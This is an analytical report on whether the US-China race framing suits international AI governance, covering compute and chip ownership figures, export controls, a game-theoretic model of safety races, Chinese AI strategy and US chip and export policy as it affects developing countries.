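# The US-China rivalry as a framing for international AI governance, and why developing countries resist it

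## Who builds AI, and who takes part in making rules for it

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards, trade rules and institutions that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Many proposals for it start from the rivalry between the United States and China, which together build most of the leading systems, and some describe AI as a race that one of the two must win. Many governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific dislike this starting point because they think it treats them as markets or as allies to recruit. They want AI to serve as a public good for development.

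Both sides of that argument rely on facts about who already owns AI technology. Broadly, the United States is far ahead, China is second, and almost everyone else buys or rents it. But some of the most quoted figures used to support this are misleading.

### The AI stack

An AI service needs four layers, which the industry calls the AI stack: chips, the data centres that house them, models, and the applications that people use.

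Training an AI model and answering users' requests take a huge amount of processing power, called compute, which comes from specialised chips. Analysts usually count compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, world capacity reached about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips from Nvidia, an American company, supply over 60% of that, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest.

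Designing chips and making them are separate businesses. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. The fast memory that feeds the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A Dutch firm, ASML, is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, as MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* records. So even the United States does not control all of this layer, though it controls enough of it to keep others out.

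The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 through export controls, government rules that limit which foreign buyers may obtain a technology. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a think-tank piece from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls because three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's. A large part of Huawei's problem is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's.

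Smugglers are getting around the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so outside observers don't know the amount with much precision.

Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a different directory and gives about 260 for all of Africa, 4,438 for the United States and around 369 for China. Because the two directories differ by almost a thousand on the United States alone, the African figure should be compared only with others from the same directory.

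A bigger problem is that a count treats all data centres as equal. Stanford HAI warns that its counts do not reflect size, computing capacity or use. Taken as a ranking of AI power, they would wrongly put China behind Germany. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee holds about fourteen times as much, but a directory would count each as one data centre.

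Compute is the better measure, but China's share depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI traced chips through customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public.

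Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's total. Google alone has around a quarter, several times the combined share of all Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use.

AI computing capacity drops off quickly outside the United States and China. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) places over 90% of leading firms' projected AI capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of public cloud chips that sorts countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Having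 a data centre does not guarantee a country control over it, as many are run by foreign companies. Microsoft has cloud regions in South Africa and Indonesia, while Huawei and Alibaba supply computing across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The poorest countries also lack basic internet access, with only about 27% of people online in low-income countries, compared with 93% in high-income ones.

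The third layer is the model, the trained program. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Using a database that Epoch AI curates by hand, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies on their own made 87 of the year's 95 notable models. China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. In March 2026 the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

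For a country that will never train a frontier model, the terms of a model's release may matter more than the developer's nationality. Developers of 45 of those 95 models offered access through an interface to their own servers, so they can change the price or cut a customer off. By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Such models are usually not fully open source, because the training data stays private, and only four of the 95 came with open-source training code. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, attaches few licence conditions, while Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial products with more than 700 million monthly users. Cai and Guan also point out that "free to download is emphatically not free to use", because somebody has to pay for the chips.

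Applications are the most open layer of the AI industry. South-East Asian companies such as Grab and GoTo have built their own AI services. Countries can also use AI heavily without a domestic AI industry. Stanford HAI reports that 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. Across countries, though, adoption rises strongly with income per person.

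### Investment, and what the figures leave out

In 2025, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The United States accounted for 83% of the world total. India received about $4.1 billion and Saudi Arabia $2 billion, and no African or Latin American country was among the fifteen largest recipients.

"Private investment" has a narrow meaning here. It covers financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It does not cover what a company spends from its own funds. Huawei's Horinger centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which is over half of China's entire 2025 figure, and a company that pays for such a building itself adds nothing to the total. (The same gap hides a great deal of American spending.)

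It also leaves out state investment. Chinese authorities run "government guidance funds", which seek a financial return while directing money towards official priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI companies.

Since 2013, private investors have put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly six to one. The ratio falls to about two and a half to one if we add the $184 billion from guidance funds to China's total and the $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counts for 2013 to 2024 to the American total. This estimate is rough because the periods do not match and the private total may already include some guidance-fund money. The United States still leads, but 23 to one overstates the gap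 between the two countries' efforts.

### What international AI governance covers

International AI governance includes both binding and voluntary rules. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, but few cover AI. The main example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Governments sign voluntary declarations far more readily, such as the one from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. UN General Assembly resolutions are also non-binding. Bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union set technical standards, which can become unavoidable even when no law requires them, once large buyers write them into their contracts.

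International AI governance also includes export controls, even though one government can write them alone, and domestic laws that have effects abroad. For example, a company based anywhere must comply with the EU's AI Act to sell AI in the European Union. Other parts are scientific assessments of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, which are the job of a new UN panel, and funding for computing, training, and public bodies that can test the AI their governments buy.

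Most states have little part in making rules for AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, similarly object that the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, are gaining influence without the participation of most of the countries they will affect. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the most say in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote but resolutions are not binding, and the least in export control arrangements and technical bodies, where decisions have more practical effect.

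Natorski holds that states keep the decisive say over agendas and commitments in negotiations, however many companies take part. This is compatible with Cai and Guan's view that cloud and model suppliers may shape what gets built in a developing country more directly than any intergovernmental agreement does.

### Developing countries, the Global South and the Group of 77

"Developing countries" usually means the lower- and middle-income states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. "Global South" overlaps with it but is looser. Cai and Guan define the term as the countries outside the core of AI's supply chains, infrastructure and rule-making, so they can include rich countries like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they define by a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation.

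A non-aligned state has a policy of dealing with both powers while refusing a standing commitment to either camp. The term comes from the Cold War and the Non-Aligned Movement, which held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961 and now has about 120 members.

The Group of 77 is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Seventy-seven states founded it in 1964, at the first UN conference on trade and development, and it now has more than 130 members, from Singapore to the world's poorest states. Members agree on a common position, which a rotating chair presents, but they want different things from AI. Cai and Guan expect the more capable states to prioritize industrial competitiveness and influence over standards, and the less capable ones infrastructure and finance.

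China does not regard itself as a member of the Group of 77, but it backs the group and negotiates alongside it, and they issue joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". These statements contain what China and more than 130 other governments could all accept, so they do not show what the others would have asked for without China. Their interests differ on some questions, because Chinese firms sell cloud services and infrastructure to many of these countries. Researchers also classify China differently. Okolo and Raji include it in the Global Majority, while Cai and Guan treat it as one of three outside powers whose rules put pressure on the Global South.

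Documents that China did not negotiate, such as the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, are better evidence of what developing countries want. The strategy's list of risks includes electronic waste, data centres' threat to water supplies, and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. Okolo and Raji link the environmental risks to the continent's experience of mining and oil pollution by foreign companies.

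### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

Cai and Guan give most of these dates.

- October 2023: The United States tightens its chip export controls. China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 78/265, on AI and sustainable development.
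- 13 June 2024: The European Union adopts its AI Act.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity, which China had promoted.
- July 2024: The African Union releases its Continental AI Strategy.
- January 2025: The United States issues a worldwide framework for chip exports, which it rescinds in May.
- 26 July 2025: China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
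- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly sets up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- July 2026: Founding of WAICO in Shanghai.

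## The race framing and its premises

The race framing is the view that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them must win. On this view, governments should judge any rule by its effect on who is ahead. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compares this framing to the space race, a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

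The idea of an AI race with China predates ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

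### Three versions of the race

People who talk about the AI race can mean three quite different contests.

In one version of the race framing, countries compete for a decisive military or technological advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI systems become good enough to do most AI research themselves. Progress then no longer depends on human researchers, so whoever reaches this point first pulls away faster and faster. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. It can then neutralise its opponents with few losses and make them shut down their AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

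Another version of the race is for market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This version doesn't depend on AGI, and Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

The last race is to spread political values. OpenAI told the US government that the right policies would help AI "built on democratic principles" beat China's authoritarian AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has combined this race with the one for decisive advantage. His "entente strategy" would have a group of allied countries build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face the allies' stronger, AI-equipped military.

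Different versions of the race framing can lead to opposite policies, each described as the way to win. Someone who expects a decisive advantage within a few years will want to keep advanced chips out of China, while someone who wants market share may prefer to sell them there, as Nvidia does, because Chinese AI that runs on American chips keeps China dependent on an American supplier.

### The argument

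The race framing rests on four claims:

1. There is a large prize for being first.
2. Only the United States and China can win it.
3. One side's gain is the other's loss.
4. So rules that slow one's own side are dangerous, and other countries matter mainly as territory to win.

The fourth claim is a conclusion drawn from the other three. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* objects that people usually argue about the race itself without stating the assumptions behind it. The claims are worth assessing separately because some are much stronger than others, and their strength depends on which race is meant.

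### The prize for being first

The strongest argument that the prize is large is the feedback loop in the dominance doctrine. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains how this loop would undermine deterrence. Nuclear powers hold back because each could still retaliate after an attack, but the first country to build AGI would have no retaliation to fear if it could keep its monopoly forever. Both sides would then have a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who criticises the race framing, also considers it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

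The case against the race framing is that AI is easy to copy. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line and that AI knowledge is "leaky". One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, of distilling an Anthropic model. Another writer for the Lowy Institute expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. But the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and the dominance doctrine holds that a lead of a few months might be enough.

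So the disagreement depends on how long the follower needs to catch up and how long the leader needs to do something irreversible. The time to catch up can be measured, at least for models that the public can use, but nobody knows how long the leader needs.

### How far apart the models are

On Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026.

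Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like these. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the two government institutes a week after the release, found the model far behind at hacking. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

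The gap also depends heavily on how the tester builds the scale. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and scored 55 on the main index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis then made the index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. By early December, Kimi was in 12th place with 47 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) considers the harder test reasonable because it better measures long, independent work.

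Kimi went from 5% behind the leader to 28% behind in about six weeks, partly because a new model took the lead, but the change of test clearly mattered a lot too. Percentage gaps should therefore be treated with caution, including the "around 3 percent" that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record and the 2.7% that Stanford reported for March.

The gap is better measured in days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a separate Artificial Analysis scale that allows comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a public closed model had reached the same score and counted the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

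The best public Chinese models appear to be roughly three to eight months behind the best public American ones. The gap between the labs may be larger, because American companies could have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private.

The American lead may also be growing. Qi suspects that American labs are pulling away because they have made distillation harder and because they increasingly use AI to improve AI. If the second explanation is right, it would be early evidence for the feedback loop. But we would also see a three-month lag if Moonshot were between releases.

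### Whether only two states can win

The second claim looks strong at the frontier, because the United States and China hold most of the world's compute and produce most of its notable models. If anything, Epoch AI's record suggests that only the United States has been winning.

The race framing is much weaker for countries below the frontier. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, accepts that the best models, compute and talent decide who dominates globally. But it calls the game "categorically different" for all other states, because they can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without building a frontier model. This works only while open models keep catching up within months, and the leading firms are trying to stop others from replicating their work. A Chatham House paper predicts that it will become harder for one or two actors to dominate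 the industry, partly because a growing market for AI with both civilian and military uses gives smaller countries an opening. For now, though, most leading AI companies are still American or Chinese.

The race framing also treats states as the competitors, which is open to question. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese firms. If a company skips a safety test to beat a domestic competitor, the rivalry with China isn't the cause.

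### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

If AI gives the winner a decisive advantage, the third claim follows, since a country that can disarm its rival has gained at the rival's expense. Without a decisive advantage, the claim is hard to defend, because the two sides can benefit from each other's work, as some American technology companies already do by using Chinese open-weight models.

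Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, draw on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO to propose five areas in which countries could cooperate on AI: farming, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, so agreement among these documents is weak evidence of what the US and China would accept. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. The other four are more convincing because progress in one country, such as better medical AI, doesn't harm people in the other.

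An arms race may also leave both sides worse off than before, even if one ends up with more power over the other. A serious AI accident that crossed borders would be the clearest example.

### Whether rules that slow one's own side are dangerous

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the best case for the fourth claim. It argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware, and so gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. On this view, Chinese calls for global rules are a way to catch up.

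That is a good argument against rules that bind only the United States, but a rule that slowed both countries equally would leave the lead unchanged. The institute argues that such limits are the wrong tool because AI is a general-purpose technology and can't be counted and capped like missiles. The case for a shared rule therefore depends largely on whether each country could check the other's compliance.

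The size of the delay also matters. If the American lead is three to eight months, a testing requirement that delayed every American lab by one month would use up between an eighth and a third of it. The extra safety might or might not justify that, but anyone who opposes a rule because of the race should estimate the delay it would cause. Campaigners usually give no estimate. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", and supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws said much the same. OpenAI's proposals for the action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support new data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules, a range so broad that the argument is weak evidence for any one of them.

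This reasoning treats the rest of the world mostly as territory to be won. In Sacks's definition of victory, other countries run the American AI stack. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wrote that AI safety would suffer most if any other country got to "set the global standard". Taken literally, that rules out Brazil and the European Union as well as China. China is also courting other countries, through cheap open-weight models and its own institutions.

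### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens if both sides believe they are in a race.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

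Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a safe victory by the rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To win, the follower has to take fewer precautions than the leader, by more than *D*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win with a level just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety is therefore worthwhile for the follower whenever

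*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader with a safety level above *D*/*e* would be overtaken, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Follower's payoff if it cuts safety to win | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
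| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match in every row because the leader cuts its precautions just enough that the follower would gain nothing by undercutting it.

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows, and only the teams' attitudes differ. The race framing is an argument for more enmity. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Someone who ranks a Chinese victory above every other danger has an enmity of at least 1. If two governments that started at 0.5 came to see each other this way, the risk of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%, even if neither had learned anything new about AI.

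The follower's enmity is especially important because it determines how much the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. So what Beijing thinks an American victory would mean for China affects how careful American labs can be. The action plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai soon after its release, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

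Supporters of the race framing can also use the model to make a serious argument for restricting China's access to chips. In the model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, and at an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 could take every precaution. But the argument works only if the restrictions increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the risk would stay at 50%.

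Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. For *n* teams that know each other's capabilities, and a *μ* smaller than *e*, the risk is

1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)).

With *μ* at 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the modelled risk is 83% for two teams and 92% for five. The increase with more competitors is a concern if the real race is between companies. Knowledge of teams' capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knew anyone's capability, even its own, the risk with two teams would be 75%. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, and public AI rankings provide that kind of information.

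The model leaves out states outside the race, which have no capability score and choose no safety level. If the disaster were global, a country that didn't care who won would face the same 80% risk as the two competitors and could do nothing to change it. In reality, a few outsiders have some power over the race, as the Netherlands does through ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a lead or enmity in these units. The paper lists several simplifications, including that every team has the same enmity, nobody is unsure about safety levels or outcomes, and the teams go straight to equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. Other limitations are bigger. The model has one finish line and one winner, so it assumes the prize that critics of the race framing dispute. It leaves out governments that regulate companies,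 harm from AI that works as intended but falls into the wrong hands, and research that makes AI both safer and more capable. It also has no treaties, although the paper suggests agreements, joint projects and trust-building as ways to avoid the worst results.

### Whether China is in the same race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race for decisive advantage is largely a story that Americans and other Westerners have told about China. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" because it could come true if enough people act on it. A Transformer article by one of his co-authors gives much of the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The country's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose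 artificial intelligence". Most importantly, the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

The article's evidence on spending is weaker. It compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese lab Zhipu with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, but leaves out China's state guidance funds and what large companies such as Huawei spend on their own data centres.

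Other evidence suggests that China does want to compete for AGI. In its 2017 plan, China set out to become the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, which sounds like an attempt to come first, though not necessarily in AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions. In the Five-Year Plan it released in March 2026, China says it will explore ways to develop general AI. Spending is also an unreliable guide to China's intentions, because export controls have left it short of advanced chips, and a country that lacks the means to race for AGI looks much like one that doesn't want to. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs when they have fewer chips and less money. Their strategy might change if they had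 more chips.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the race to decisive advantage, at least as a description of Chinese government policy so far. It would not hold for market share or technological leadership, where China is clearly competing.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the United States and China "are running very different races". Chinese companies release models that are cheap to run and free to download, and Alibaba's Qwen family has reached nearly a billion downloads. The leading American labs keep their models closed, partly for security while they pursue AGI.

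Which country is ahead depends on whether closed models are counted. Among closed and open models together, the United States leads by about three months on Raschka's measure. Among open-weight models alone, China leads by about the same amount. In early December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi. The open-weight ranking may be more useful to a government that wants to run AI on its own machines.

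The difference in openness between American and Chinese AI models may not last. Nvidia has released an open model, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants the United States to lower its barriers to open-source AI. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download the companies' models.

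## What the United States proposes

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The US-led resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and for help for developing countries to share in the benefits. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

American policy changed less than those two moments suggest. The Biden administration, which led the resolution, also restricted chip sales to China and later drew up a worldwide system of chip quotas. Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted to keep China behind. But the Trump administration stopped seeking agreement among all states on AI safety and began asking individual countries to buy American AI.

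### From Paris to the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach in a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said the speech aimed to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed in July 2025. Two of its three parts are about innovation and infrastructure at home, and the third extends the race to foreign policy. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the United States leads in data centres, chips and models, and wants to turn that lead into a lasting alliance. If American companies don't meet other countries' demand for AI, the plan argues, these countries will "turn to our rivals". It therefore calls on the government to help export the full American stack, including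 its technical standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

The same customers could pass American technology on to China, or sell China products that American firms are barred from selling there. The plan therefore asks partners to copy US export controls. It proposes using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against those that undercut the controls. The rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

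The plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among those that have proposed AI rules or strategies. It criticizes such efforts for burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct that promote un-American values, and Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last criticism is about China, so if Kenya or Brazil asked the UN for stricter AI rules, American diplomats following this plan would have reason to oppose the request even if China had no part in it.

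### Chip controls and country tiers

Under US export controls, a company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a controlled destination applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each type of application. Under a "presumption of approval" the company will normally get a licence, and under a "presumption of denial" it normally won't.

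In January 2025, just before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. According to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule set a presumption of approval for sales to a group of close allies and a presumption of denial for sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The middle tier contained all other countries, including most developing ones. Each could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, after which the presumption switched to denial.

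An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country over three years. Huawei's data centre at Horinger alone holds more than that. The quota was the same for every country, whatever its size. Most African countries were unlikely to buy anywhere near that many, but the quota could have limited the growth of a national AI industry in India or Brazil.

The rule caused a "backlash from allies and partners", according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this left the rule legally in force. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

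The non-enforcement may also have allowed Chinese companies to use subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026). The number of chips is unknown, though one source in the supply chain told Reuters it was hundreds of thousands.

The Commerce Department kept changing its approach during 2026. In January it made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In March the department was considering whether to make large foreign buyers of chips invest in American AI infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported.

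Commerce tightened the controls on third countries with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule and adds two requirements that matter a great deal to developing countries.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Brazil without a licence while a Brazilian competitor needs one, which makes it easier for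 Brazil to rent AI from an American company than to own it.

The second requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means a total processing performance of at least 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian data centre that bought its chips for local customers can't start renting a thousand of them to a Chinese firm without a licence.

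This requirement is sensible because, as BIS (2026) explains, companies can now use advanced chips remotely from countries that could never import them, which makes a control on physical shipments easy to avoid. But the data centre's host country bears much of the cost, since it may lose Chinese customers. Under these controls, a developing country can get the world's best chips if it accepts that the US government has a say in who uses them.

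### The American AI Exports Program

The United States promotes its AI abroad mainly through the American AI Exports Program. Trump ordered its creation in one of three executive orders signed alongside the Action Plan, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). American companies form a consortium and propose a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. The Commerce Department selects consortia, and other agencies then help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The department invited proposals on 16 March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

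A complete package appeals to governments with few engineers because they don't have to work out which chips suit which model or negotiate with a dozen suppliers. But replacing one part later becomes harder, particularly if their staff have only ever worked with that system.

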